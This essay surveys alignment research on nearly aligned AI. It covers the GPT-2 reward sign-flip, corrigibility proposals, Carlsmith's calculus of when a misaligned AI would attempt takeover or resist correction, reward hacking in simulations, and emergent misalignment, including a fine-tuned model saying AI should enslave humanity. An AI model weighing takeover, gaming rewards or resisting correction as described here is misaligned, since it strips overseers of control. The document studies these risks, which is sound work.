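The bliss virus is a poor example of an outcome worse than extinction, because it also ends in extinction, though a pleasant one. The draft is really comparing it with an AI that leaves people alone. The developer thought a machine that nobody had tried to make friendly was fairly likely to do this, because evolution had no concern for other species either, yet it produced humans, who protect whales at some sacrifice to themselves. If indifferent AIs usually kill everyone, as most people in this debate believe, the draft's examples give much less reason to think such AIs are the safer choice.

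One reader objected that developers are too unreliable to get close to a Friendly design, so they are far more likely to build an AI that just kills everyone. That may be true of developers in general, but it doesn't help someone who already has a 95 percent design.

A later commenter replaced the minefield with a landscape whose height represents value. In it, most AI designs lie on a wide, flat plain where everyone simply dies. Friendly AI is a tall, narrow peak in the middle, surrounded by a pit much deeper than the peak is high. The commenter said they would prefer the plain if developers were more likely to end up in the pit than on the peak.

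The picture assumes that the pit is wide and deep. One argument for its width is that a good future has to avoid pain, boredom, loneliness and injustice all at once, while a single serious failure is enough to make a future bad. But as another participant pointed out, bad futures can be easier to reach even if the worst future is no further from zero in value than the best one.

Researchers connected with MIRI discussed this question in a 2013 strategy conversation that Open Philanthropy recorded. One speaker wanted to know how AIs worse than a paperclip maximiser are distributed around Friendly ones, and how much extra work it would take to get past them. The speaker expected to find out by trying to build the systems, not "from a philosopher's chair".

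### The sign error at OpenAI

A small accident of this kind happened when Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues were training OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a particular style, such as a cheerful one. They describe the work in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). People compared four continuations at a time and picked the best. A second model learned to predict their choices and supplied the reward. The training score was this reward minus the usual penalty for straying from the original model, and that penalty kept the text fluent.

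While tidying the code, somebody introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole score usually produces gibberish, because it also rewards the model for straying from natural English. But this bug reversed the sign of the penalty for straying too, which presumably cancelled the first reversal and left that penalty working as intended. The model therefore learned to write fluent English that people would rate as low as possible. Raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage.

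The researchers were asleep while this happened and discovered it only after training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, could have prevented it by letting anyone rating the text halt the training.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" describes a model whose goal was accidentally reversed, and calls the result "maximally bad output". The output was close to the worst possible under the rating instructions, but very far from the worst by human values. It did little harm, and the model couldn't stop its makers from correcting the mistake. Still, the accident shows that a system can keep working when its goal is reversed. People's precise descriptions of what they didn't want helped the model produce it.

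A company that made drug-discovery software later tried something similar on purpose, to find out how dangerous its model could be. Within six hours, it found one of the most potent known chemical weapons and many molecules that the model rated as deadlier.

### How likely a reversed goal is

In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a discussion prompted by the OpenAI accident, participants tried to estimate the chance of a similar mistake in a far more powerful AI. One put it near zero, because the AI would have to be almost perfect apart from the one bug. An AI with a poor description of human values would use people as raw material whether the sign in front of that description was positive or negative. This argument is reassuring about AI projects in general, but less so about a 95 percent design, which by assumption gets almost everything else right.

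Another participant considered an AI that starts with no knowledge and trains on the reverse of the intended goal. They thought there was less than a one in a million chance that it would kill everyone before anybody noticed. They had made this mistake many times, and the system had usually failed to learn anything. They argued that even if it did learn, its behaviour would look wrong long before it was clever enough to deceive anyone. This argument persuaded a more worried participant, who lowered their estimate from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 30,000 but still thought that negligence or an unusually fast learner could let the bug through.

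The participant who gave the one-in-a-million figure worried more about a system that already knows a great deal about the world when developers give it a goal, and that then takes the goal literally. They doubted that anyone would build AI this way. Language models do acquire most of their knowledge before developers train them on human preferences, as GPT-2 did. But preference training changes a model gradually, so anyone monitoring its behaviour should notice a reversed goal early.

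Faults like the one in MisconfiguredMinds are probably more common, but nobody has a good way to estimate how often they would lead to a future worse than extinction. One reader of a proposal about the dangers of mediocre safety work asked for a more realistic example than either of Tomasik's. They couldn't see why doing only 95 percent of the necessary alignment research (work on giving AIs the right goals) would be likely to produce either outcome.

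Two other commenters disagreed about how common near misses would be among the futures in which people survive. The one who expected near misses to dominate thought full success extremely unlikely. If misaligned AIs spare humanity 5 percent of the time and developers have a 20 percent chance of full success, only about one in six surviving futures has a misaligned AI in charge. If developers have a 1 percent chance, about five in six do. These fractions don't measure how bad the surviving futures would be, and many might be tolerable.

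### How much suffering counts

A single reversed value does limited damage if all values matter equally. Suppose again that an AI divides 100 units of resources among 20 goods, and that total value is the sum of their square roots. This time it has one good backwards and uses that good's 5 units to produce an equal amount of harm. The future is still worth 90 percent of the best one. It becomes as bad as extinction only if that harm counts 19 times as much as an equal amount of any of the goods, and worse than extinction if the harm counts for more than that.

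Many people do give extreme suffering that much weight or more. Their ethics also determine how small the chance of a reversed goal must be before they would choose a nearly Friendly AI over extinction. Suppose the AI produces a future worth 95 unless its goal is reversed, in which case it produces the worst future possible:

| How bad the worst future is, compared with how good the best is | Largest acceptable chance of a reversed goal |
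|---|---|
| Equally bad | 49% |
| 1,000 times as bad | About 1 in 1,000 |
| A million times as bad | About 1 in a million |

With a chance of 1 in 30,000, the AI is an excellent bet for the first two people and a terrible one for the third.

Tomasik makes a similar point about people whose main goal is to reduce suffering. If the future would otherwise contain only a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible, an AI that opposes suffering can remove at most that millionth. If its goal were reversed, the AI could multiply suffering by a million. By this simple calculation, giving it the goal does more harm than good if the chance of a reversal is greater than one in a million. Tomasik still thought that concern about suffering probably does a lot of good among researchers, but he was less sure about writing it into an AI.

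### More alignment work, or different work

Tomasik sketched a curve of near-miss risk against the amount of alignment research, and compared it to the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue rises and then falls as the tax rate increases. There are no near misses without alignment research, because AIs then have goals unrelated to people, and none with perfect research. The risk peaks somewhere in between, so more research increases it until developers pass the peak. The curve leaves out every other source of suffering, and Tomasik didn't know which side of the peak the world was on.

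That became the main disagreement in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion that MichaelStJules (2021) started with *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*. (An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale.) The AI safety researcher steve2152 compared building an AI to throwing a dart. The bullseye is a wonderful future, parts of the board around it are terrible, and missing the board scores zero. If most developers would miss the board, improving their aim could make things worse. But every developer wants an AI that does roughly what they ask, and steve2152 thought obvious methods would be enough to hit the board, so better aim would mostly move darts towards the bullseye.

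MichaelStJules was not convinced, arguing that designs closer to the bullseye might also create more minds that could suffer. MichaelStJules also quoted Muehlhauser, by then at Open Philanthropy, as saying that whenever he examined a particular AI-related project, he found it nearly as likely to do harm as good. steve2152 replied that Muehlhauser was probably talking about governance, and that much technical research has no plausible downside. For example, it is better to study what happens when a cosmic ray flips a bit than to leave the question alone.

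I find this answer persuasive for research on preventing reversals, but it doesn't apply to research that brings an AI's goals closer to human values without making the worst errors less likely.

The proposal about mediocre safety work described a more ordinary way in which partial success could backfire, using an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that couldn't be trusted around the house, so its makers have to solve some alignment problems before they can sell it. Garfinkel saw this as a good incentive, but the proposal warned that a weak solution might be enough to sell the robot, and that the profits would pay for more powerful machines that the same solution couldn't control. It suggested interviewing members of safety projects confidentially and publishing only a few facts about each project, such as whether it had a process for managing accidental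 harm and whether anyone independent had checked it.

Gloor came to think that which parts of alignment research people do first may matter more than whether the research as a whole reduces suffering. He recommended "fail-safe" measures, which limit the suffering an AI causes if its developers fail to control it. Researchers could compare ways of specifying values by how badly each one fails, and solve the problems behind the worst near misses first. They could also give an AI a simpler backup goal that takes over if the main one fails certain safety criteria. For early experiments, Gloor suggested dummy goals that are easy to program and would do little damage if the AI unexpectedly became very powerful. He thought people with almost any moral view could support such measures, though they would still have to agree on the criteria that trigger a backup goal.

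### Keeping a design away from its opposite

*Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) proposes a principle that addresses SignFlip directly. A hyperexistential risk is a risk of a future worse than extinction, and hyperexistential separation means choosing a design that no small error could turn into one that produces such a future. An AI with an exact description of human values fails this test because the description also identifies the worst possible future. A blackmailer could also threaten the AI with that future.

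Adding a decoy to the AI's goals might limit the harm if the sign of those goals flipped. Developers could tell the AI that the worst thing in the universe, far worse than any torture, is a piece of paper with a certain meaningless string of characters on it. If its goals flipped, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. Yudkowsky expected this to fail because the AI would realise that nobody would have a reason to make the paper if its own goals didn't mention it, and would delete the decoy when it designed its successor. A better decoy would be something harmless that happens occasionally anyway, with just enough weight for the AI to make a small effort to prevent it.

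Yudkowsky preferred not to give an early AI a full account of what people value, because that information could be dangerous. Without it, the AI could still do limited tasks and avoid every side effect that its operators hadn't approved. If it had to learn from human judgements, people could give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". Reversing its goal might then still kill everyone, but it wouldn't direct the AI towards torture in particular. Yudkowsky accepted that any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it, but he thought developers could keep much further away from the worst futures because so few goals lead to them.

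This conflicts with indirect normativity, and Yudkowsky concluded that early systems shouldn't try to learn everything people value. Giving death and torture the same label also has a drawback, because an AI that can't tell them apart has no reason to prefer death when it can avoid only one of them.

Separation also does little about suffering that an AI causes by accident. One participant in the discussion of the pit suggested almost the opposite approach of working out what consciousness is and teaching the AI what suffering means. This might rule out the worst futures without the AI having to learn the rest of human values. It would help with worker programs that suffer, and perhaps with the abnormal brains in MisconfiguredMinds, but it would give an AI with a reversed goal the information it needed. Developers who think accidental suffering is the greater danger therefore have a reason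 to include the knowledge that Yudkowsky wanted to leave out.

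## Whether a nearly aligned AI would accept correction or seek control

A developer whose design is 95 percent right could launch the AI and fix the rest later if the AI were corrigible, meaning disposed to let its developers correct it, retrain it or shut it down. If the AI instead took over, gaining control over the future that humans could not reverse, the developer could not fix the remaining 5 percent.

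### Carlsmith's definition of value fragility

Most early writing on fragile values concerned the future an AI would create once it was in charge. In 2024 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, asked whether fragility also affects an AI's decision to take charge.

He defines value fragility in terms of two agents whose values on reflection differ slightly. An agent's values on reflection are the consistent ones it would endorse after thinking them through. If someone optimises the future very hard for one agent's values, the other should by default expect to find the result nearly worthless.

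Carlsmith separates the claim that a slight error in values would be ruinous from the claim that agents who start out slightly different will still disagree after they reflect. Either claim could be true without the other. Very different people might converge on the same values, even if a slight error in those values would be ruinous. Or people might still have different values after reflection, but each would be happy in a future the others designed. Carlsmith guesses that slightly different versions of one person would often converge. He also wouldn't be surprised if he found most other people's ideal futures pretty great.

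It therefore matters to a developer whether "95 percent" describes an AI's values before or after reflection. If reflection converges, an AI whose values are slightly wrong at launch may reason its way to the right ones. Otherwise, its score at launch is weak evidence of the values it will eventually act on.

One AI's values can also be fragile relative to another's without the reverse being true. An AI that wants at least one paperclip to exist would be content in a universe full of them, but a paperclip maximiser would be very dissatisfied with a universe that had just one. Carlsmith thinks the intensity of optimisation matters too. An AI with slightly odd concepts of helpfulness and honesty may behave much like one with the ordinary concepts, until it searches such a wide range of options that the two sets of concepts no longer pick out similar actions, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

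### When a takeover would be easy

If an AI has already taken over, its values determine what happens next, so the fragility of value matters for the reason Yudkowsky gave in 2009. Carlsmith finds that worry reasonable, but he doesn't think fragility explains why a superintelligence that could take over easily and in many different ways would do so.

A nearly aligned AI could have reason to seek control even if it only slightly preferred being in charge. Suppose a future run by humans would give it 99 percent of what it could possibly want. The remaining 1 percent would be enough reason to take over if a takeover were almost certain to work and the AI had at least one way to do it that involved nothing it objected to.

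The same reasoning applies to an AI with perfect values. Carlsmith quotes a 2022 passage in which Yudkowsky described two ways to build a safe superintelligence. One is a "Sovereign" that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, so people can safely let it run the galaxies even though they have no power to stop it. The other is a corrigible AI that doesn't quite share humanity's values but "somehow fails to kill us" or take over. The Sovereign still takes over, although people should like the result. Carlsmith allows that a virtuous AI might refuse any takeover because it values fairness and pluralism, but a developer would have to instil that refusal in addition to good goals.

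Raising a design from 95 to 100 percent therefore doesn't necessarily make it more willing to accept correction. It may only make correction unnecessary.

### When a takeover would be hard

An AI that might fail to gain control has more to weigh than one sure to succeed. Carlsmith lists how satisfied it would be with the best peaceful outcome, how much it wants power, how much it objects to what it would have to do to gain control, how likely it is to succeed, and how much it fears failure.

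Suppose an AI with no scruples scores a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. It will attempt a takeover whenever its percentage chance of success is higher than its score for the best peaceful future. If its values and human values are fragile with respect to each other, it might score that future at 2, and it would try at any chance above 2 percent. If it scores the peaceful future at 90, it needs a chance above 90 percent. If both AIs also had an aversion to lying and violence that took 12 points off any attempt, the first would need a chance above 14 percent, and the second would never try, because even certain success would score only 88.

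Fragility matters a great deal here because it applies to the AI's values too. The AI would dislike what people did with the universe, just as people would dislike what the AI did with it. Carlsmith thinks this partly explains why so many writers expect humans and AIs to be adversaries by default.

The dispute between the graded and threshold views also affects whether the AI would resist correction. Suppose the AI would value a future run by humans about as much as humans would value one run by the AI. If the graded view is right, a 95 percent friendly AI would score the human-run future at about 95 out of 100 and gain little by preventing it. If the threshold view is right, the AI would see that future as almost worthless. A near miss would then be ruinous for people, and the AI would have a strong motive to stop them from repairing it.

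That motive could be weaker if some of the AI's goals are short-term, such as finishing its current task well, because a takeover would interfere with them. It could also be weaker if humans never optimise the future hard enough to make it worthless to the AI.

### Giving the AI less to gain

Carlsmith suggests that people could make the peaceful outcome more attractive to the AI. This is much easier if a small amount of resources would nearly satisfy it.

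Suppose the AI has no scruples and places no value on a future run by humans, but people promise it a thousandth of all future resources. If its utility is linear in resources, it will still try to seize control whenever its chance of success is better than one in a thousand. If that thousandth would give it 99 percent of the utility it could ever have, it needs a better than 99 percent chance. The promise deters the AI less if the AI doubts it. If it thinks people are only 50 percent likely to keep their word, any chance of success above 49.5 percent is enough.

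People could also be nice to AIs, in the sense of caring somewhat how things go by the AIs' own standards. Carlsmith thinks some human values already include this, and that institutions could make up for what those values lack. But he sees limits to niceness, since a person might like to be nice to every ant and never act on it because other priorities always come first.

In a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill imagined a superintelligence that values only paperclips but is risk-averse, so it would rather have a guaranteed quantity of resources than an even chance of double or nothing. He thought such an AI would prefer a guaranteed salary to a gamble in which it would either rule the world or be caught and shut off by people.

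Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, doubted that working for a salary would be the safe choice for an AI, because it would have to trust that people won't replace it and that no other AI will seize everything. He imagined someone who thinks life today is perfect and must choose between a button that leaves humans to look after the world and a button that guarantees the world stays as it is. That person would press the second. A philosopher who was writing a paper with MacAskill on risk-averse AIs replied that Harms's example made takeover risk-free. If the second button also carried a 50 percent chance of immediate death, the first might look better.

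The two largely agreed in the end. Risk aversion restrains an AI only while it thinks people are more likely to pay it than a rebellion is to succeed. MacAskill's co-author found this plausible for moderately powerful AIs, and hoped those AIs' work would help researchers prevent extremely powerful misaligned ones.

### Many AIs instead of one

Carlsmith found no strong reason to think that fragility matters less if many AIs share power, though people often feel that it does. If one AI with slightly wrong values would fill the universe with paperclips, a hundred of them might fill it with paperclips, staples and drawing pins, which is no better for someone who cares about none of these. The AIs might also bargain until they act like a single agent with merged goals, although Carlsmith wanted evidence that this would happen.

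One reader gave the example of a completely selfish person. Everyone else has different values and, together, billions of times more power, yet laws and moral norms lead them to leave this person and their possessions alone. The reader hoped that AIs would treat humans the same way. Another reader pointed out that when many agents interact, they reward cooperation because each wants the others to cooperate.

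The selfish person is a weaker example than it looks. The laws that protect a selfish person also protect everyone else, so other people have their own reasons to keep them. AIs, however, might need laws among themselves without needing any that protect humans.

Sharing power reduces what each AI can gain from a takeover. Suppose twenty AIs have to act together and would divide the gains equally. An AI with linear utility would then value success at 5 points instead of 100. If it values the peaceful future at 2 points and has no scruples, it would need better than a 40 percent chance of success to prefer a takeover, compared with 2 percent for an AI acting alone.

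### The corrigibility basin

In all these calculations, correction is a setback that the AI has to weigh against its own goals. In 2017 Christiano proposed building AIs for which correction isn't a setback. He used "corrigible" broadly, to describe an AI that helps people find out whether they built the right system, fix their mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control.

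Christiano had in mind an AI that acts on the present preferences of the person overseeing it. When the overseer presses the off button, the AI turns off because that is what the overseer wants. It can predict this without a precise theory of human values, just as it can predict that the overseer doesn't want to hear lies. Christiano expected smarter AIs to make fewer mistakes about what their overseers want.

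Christiano also claimed that corrigibility is a broad "basin of attraction", so an AI that starts close enough will move towards good behaviour. Most agents would rather build successors that share their own values, errors included, whereas a corrigible agent would rather build ones that share its overseer's values. Even if it knows those values only roughly, it knows that the overseer would like it to understand them better. Christiano compared ordinary systems to someone crossing a balance beam, and corrigible ones to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine.

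Suppose an AI's values are off by 5 points, and each round of redesign halves the error. After five rounds the error is about 0.16 points. If each round also introduces a new error of 1 point, the total settles at about 2 points. If each AI instead passes on its old errors and each round adds 1 point, the total reaches 10 points after five rounds and keeps growing. Redesign can shrink the errors only if they leave the AI willing to accept correction.

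An AI can therefore be very close to human values and still be outside the basin. Christiano warned about systems that share their overseer's long-term values and accept correction only because it serves those values. Once their values differ slightly, such an AI and its overseer become adversaries. An AI that knows much less about what people want, but wants them to be able to correct it, could be safer.

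Yudkowsky suggested that corrigible behaviour seems easy to predict only from a human point of view. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky also argued that nobody should rely on corrigibility until people can state it simply enough to check it themselves. An AI that seemed corrigible when less capable than humans might reconsider corrigibility once it was much smarter, and then behave in extreme ways. Christiano replied that the principle would shape how the AI reasoned, so the AI wouldn't be examining it from outside. He conceded that a system that learns corrigibility could still fail in unfamiliar situations, and that corrigibility alone would not protect against this.

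In a later discussion of the idea, one participant said the basin doesn't exist yet. They thought an AI would drift out of it unless someone first worked out how a mind can keep its motives while it learns and revises its basic concepts. Training also requires a measure of corrigibility to reward, and nobody has a perfect one because corrigibility depends partly on an AI's motives. An AI that lets people switch it off may be deferring to them or waiting for a better opportunity.

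### Corrigibility as the only goal

Developers would normally want an AI that does something useful, such as curing cancer, and also accepts correction. In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Harms argued that this combination is fragile. The AI can't cure cancer if someone shuts it down, so its main goal gives it a reason to get around the requirement to accept correction. A main goal of making the world good would give it the same reason.

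Harms proposes making corrigibility the AI's only goal. Such an AI would protect itself only so that people still had a working tool, and would stop doing so as soon as they told it to shut down. It would acquire resources only when told to, report anything that might be going wrong, and keep its actions careful and limited. Harms hopes that nearly corrigible AIs would help people make them fully corrigible, as in Christiano's basin of attraction.

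On the coverage reading, this AI is 0 percent friendly, because its goals include none of the things people value. Harms accepts that it would be amoral and would serve whoever was in charge of it. He called the plan "extremely dangerous" and said it would be much wiser to slow AI development. When he gave the interview, practically nobody had tested the idea, and he was looking for collaborators to start doing so.

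Another remedy leaves the AI's other goals in place and changes the reward it gets for accepting correction. If an AI expects 10 points of reward for keeping its present goal and 6 if its developers update it, it has a reason to give up as many as 4 points to prevent the update. Developers could ask it to predict the reward it would get if it could refuse the update without losing any reward, then give it that amount when it accepts. The AI gets 10 points either way, so it gains nothing by resisting. Agents that learned goals of this kind in two simple grid worlds behaved as intended.

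### Why capable AIs might resist anyway

Yudkowsky and Soares expect capable AIs to resist correction by default. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they refer readers to a discussion titled "Intelligent (Usually) Implies Incorrigible". Bostrom's reason for an AI to protect its goals is also a reason for it to keep itself running. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue in the book that if an AI has a huge mix of preferences, "at least one is likely to be open-ended", so the AI could always satisfy it slightly better with more matter and energy.

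Explaining the mistake to the AI wouldn't help. Harms and Wiblin discussed what would happen if evolution were an engineer who could complain to humans about birth control. People would understand that their designer had wanted them to have as many children as possible, but they would keep using birth control.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written after the book came out and shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith accepts much of this. He grants that if an AI has long-term goals that are not exactly right, optimising for them extremely hard would create a nearly worthless world, and he finds it plausible that current training methods produce strange motives. But he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares move too quickly from an AI having one open-ended preference to it attempting a takeover. The preference gives the AI some reason to take over, but its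 scruples and its fear of failure may outweigh that reason. They wouldn't if a takeover had almost no downside for the AI, which the book's argument seems to assume.

He adds that developers can aim for an AI that follows instructions safely and refuses to seek power, and don't have to build one whose favourite future is good. Such an AI would refuse certain kinds of action, much as an honest person refuses to tell a lie even to prevent five later lies. It would let people shut it down today, even though it then couldn't follow any instructions tomorrow.

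Yudkowsky has argued that powerful agents will end up maximising a consistent utility function, because others can exploit an agent that doesn't. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay for each swap and end up where they started. Carlsmith replies that an agent with a rule against lying needn't have circular preferences at any given moment. We can describe it as caring now about not lying now, and caring later about not lying then. He doubts this pattern would disadvantage a capable AI enough to make the AI abandon it.

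### The holes in a rule

Carlsmith concedes that people will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making money over ten years without breaking the law. The goal then conflicts with the rule that limits how the AI may pursue it. An AI with a rule against lying, for example, may look for a way to take over without lying. An AI that gives its rule too little weight will break it when the gain is large enough, while one that gives it too much may become too cautious to be useful.

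The danger from gaps in an AI's scruples depends on how many plans it has available. If each possible route to a takeover had an independent 1 percent chance of not being ruled out by those scruples, the chance that at least one route remained open would be about 10 percent with ten routes, 63 percent with a hundred, and almost 100 percent with a thousand. Using security and monitoring to reduce the number of routes therefore makes imperfect scruples much more valuable.

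Carlsmith thinks an AI's scruples can be imperfect and still be good enough. His analogy is a program that sorts photographs of cats, which can do so correctly even if its concept of a cat differs from ours. The difference would matter much more if we asked the program for the most cat-like image possible. Refusing to go rogue resembles sorting, since the AI only has to recognise dangerous actions and reject them, rather than find the most obedient action possible.

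Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some strange cases. Even two honest people would classify some odd cases differently. The AI is unsafe only if the difference shows up when it has a real chance to seize power and schmonesty permits the attempt. Carlsmith says he has seen arguments that value is fragile, but no comparable argument that a small change in a corrigible AI's motives would probably lead it to seek power.

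The cat example has a weakness, because nothing in a photograph is trying to get past the classifier, whereas an AI with a long-term goal might look for actions that its scruples fail to recognise. Carlsmith acknowledges this danger, and he also worries about AIs that behave well in training to hide their goals. His argument is strongest for AIs that have no long-term goals, or that pursue them only when instructed to.

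### Intermediate AIs and superintelligence

Carlsmith is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate capability. They could do valuable research, including on how to make later AIs safe, but people could still deny them most ways of seizing power and judge much of their work. A few copies might go rogue on unusual inputs, and the rest could help deal with them. If such AIs followed instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of late 2025, he thinks that could be enough to get a great deal of useful work from them.

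He is much more pessimistic about superintelligence. He thinks people might be able to control one with strange motives, but finds the prospect extremely scary. By the time one exists, he wants researchers to have found either a way to make AI motives much more human-like or a different method of building AI that gives them more precise control.

MacAskill hopes for a similar progression, in which people align an AI slightly below human level, then use its help to align the next one, and so on. But errors could accumulate. If there were five steps, each with an independent 95 percent chance of success, the chain would succeed only about 77 percent of the time.

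### Imperfect and catastrophic misalignment

In the same 2025 review, MacAskill complained that Yudkowsky and Soares conflate two kinds of misalignment. An imperfectly aligned AI doesn't always do what its developer or user wanted. A catastrophically misaligned one tries to disempower humanity when it gets the chance. He thought there was plenty of evidence for imperfect alignment but not much for catastrophic misalignment.

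In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed that alignment doesn't have to be perfect, but argued that a weak AI that behaves well enough to keep its customers is not aligned in the way a superintelligence would need to be. He also thought gradual progress would help very little, and compared it to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

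Bensinger quoted a comment in which Yudkowsky explained why there is little in the book about his old fragility thesis. Yudkowsky thinks current technology is too crude to produce "that kind of close miss", such as an AI that cares about love, happiness and novelty but not about music and freedom. He expects an AI to get some values roughly right in training, then pursue extreme versions of them that look nothing like what its developers hoped for.

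In his response, MacAskill put the risk of an AI takeover between 1 and 40 percent, leaning towards the lower end. He asked how anyone could be so confident that present alignment work, with help from AIs and perhaps more time, would fall short. Bensinger's objection is a good reason not to treat a well-behaved chatbot as proof of safety, but it doesn't establish that an AI with small faults will usually try to take over.

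MacAskill's distinction changed Harms's mind. Harms had assumed that any imperfectly aligned machine with a real opportunity to disempower people would cause a catastrophe. He then realised that his own research contained a counterexample, because an AI that is close enough to corrigible is imperfectly aligned but probably wouldn't take every such opportunity. He apologised for missing this. He still thought that making a nearly corrigible AI fully corrigible would take slow, careful work, and he predicted that the company that builds the first AGI won't concentrate on ensuring that the AI keeps behaving well in unfamiliar situations.

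## What trained models show about small faults in values

Nobody has built a nearly Friendly superintelligence, so nobody has seen what a small fault in its values would do. But researchers can study small faults in existing models by giving them a slightly wrong reward or a small amount of bad training, then measuring whether the damage grows, spreads to other behaviour or disappears with correction.

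### When a learned reward stops helping

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a chatbot optimises too hard for a reward model, which predicts the replies people will prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they treated a large reward model's scores as the truth instead. They then trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its labels to serve as proxies.

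One way to optimise a proxy is to generate n replies and keep the one it scores highest. Another is reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. With both methods, the true score rose at first and later fell. For the best of n replies, the results fitted a simple formula:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The score starts at zero, peaks when d is α/(2β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

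The decline can be slow. If the true score peaked at the best of 100 replies, the formula implies that the chatbot would lose all its gains only when choosing from about five million. The formula for reinforcement learning has log d in place of d inside the brackets and gives a curve with a similar shape.

Larger proxies and more data gave better true scores, and α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. This fits the graded view better than the threshold view. But the experiment could not produce a catastrophe, because the worst possible result was a bad reply. The stand-in for human judgement was also a neural network, which may have shared some of the proxies' blind spots.

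Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons. Theorists are still trying to explain these curves. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) separates the amount of preference data from how far the chatbot may move from its starting point, and describes accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal.

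### Sudden changes as capability rises

A gradual decline gives developers time to notice it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found that the decline can also be abrupt. They wrote nine flawed rewards for agents in four simulations: road traffic, a COVID epidemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Then they made the agents more capable, mostly by enlarging their networks.

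In one traffic simulation, an agent controls a car joining a motorway. The designers want short journeys but reward the agent for high average speed. Small agents merge, which slows the other cars slightly. Larger agents stop the car before it merges, so the motorway traffic doesn't slow down. This raises the average speed, but the stopped car never finishes its journey.

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly once the agent passed a certain size. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, so a developer who measured closeness by correlation could have thought the design nearly right. Tests on smaller agents would not have revealed the problem either.

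The type of error seems to have mattered. Four of the nine proxies rewarded the right things but gave them the wrong weights, and larger agents did worse with only one of these. The other five measured the wrong thing, or measured the right thing in too few places, and larger agents did worse with four of them. Nine hand-made examples can't establish a general rule, though, and an Atari agent whose proxy had a weighting error, too light a penalty for jerky movement, also got worse when it trained for longer.

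Gao and colleagues found that a larger chatbot didn't exploit the proxy any more than a smaller one did. They compared chatbots with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the true score peaked at almost the same distance from the original chatbot for both. But they compared only two sizes on one kind of task, and Pan's larger agents found strategies that the smaller ones had not used.

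### One bad habit that spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a fault trained into one part of a model's behaviour spread to other parts. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's finished GPT-4o model on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, with no warning that the code was unsafe. They called the result emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

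According to Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humanity.

In the original tests, training on the same insecure code did not produce broad misalignment when the requests explained that the code was for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

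In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect by training models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked how to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank. Training on subtly wrong advice made models slightly more misaligned than training on absurdly wrong advice.

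Researchers also found a likely mechanism in GPT-4o, a pattern of activity they called the "toxic persona" feature. It responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. A model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. Training it to give bad advice may strengthen a character who would give such advice, along with that character's other habits.

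This is a problem for the phone-book comparison, in which a person can lose one value and keep all the others. If a model's good behaviour comes from a single character, damage to one value can affect the rest, and a developer can't estimate the harm from a fault by counting the values it directly concerns.

But the spread of misalignment has limits. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how far each test question was from the bad training examples in the model's internal representation before fine-tuning. More distant questions were less likely to produce misaligned answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), the rate of misaligned answers ranged from 17 to 35 percent across several models and subjects.

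### When only 5 percent of the training is bad

The models in those experiments trained only on bad examples. To find out how much bad data causes misalignment, Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared in their tests when about 25 percent of the health advice was bad, but for code the figure was 75 percent. With 5 percent bad data they found no misalignment, although the toxic persona feature was already more active.

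Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that a fault can remain when the bad training data is diluted with good data. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it the usual test questions. Even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time. But when they told it to write its answers in a Python template, which resembled the insecure code, the rate was 25 percent. With the same template, the rate was 22 percent for a model trained on only 20 percent insecure code, and models trained on 5 percent still showed some misalignment.

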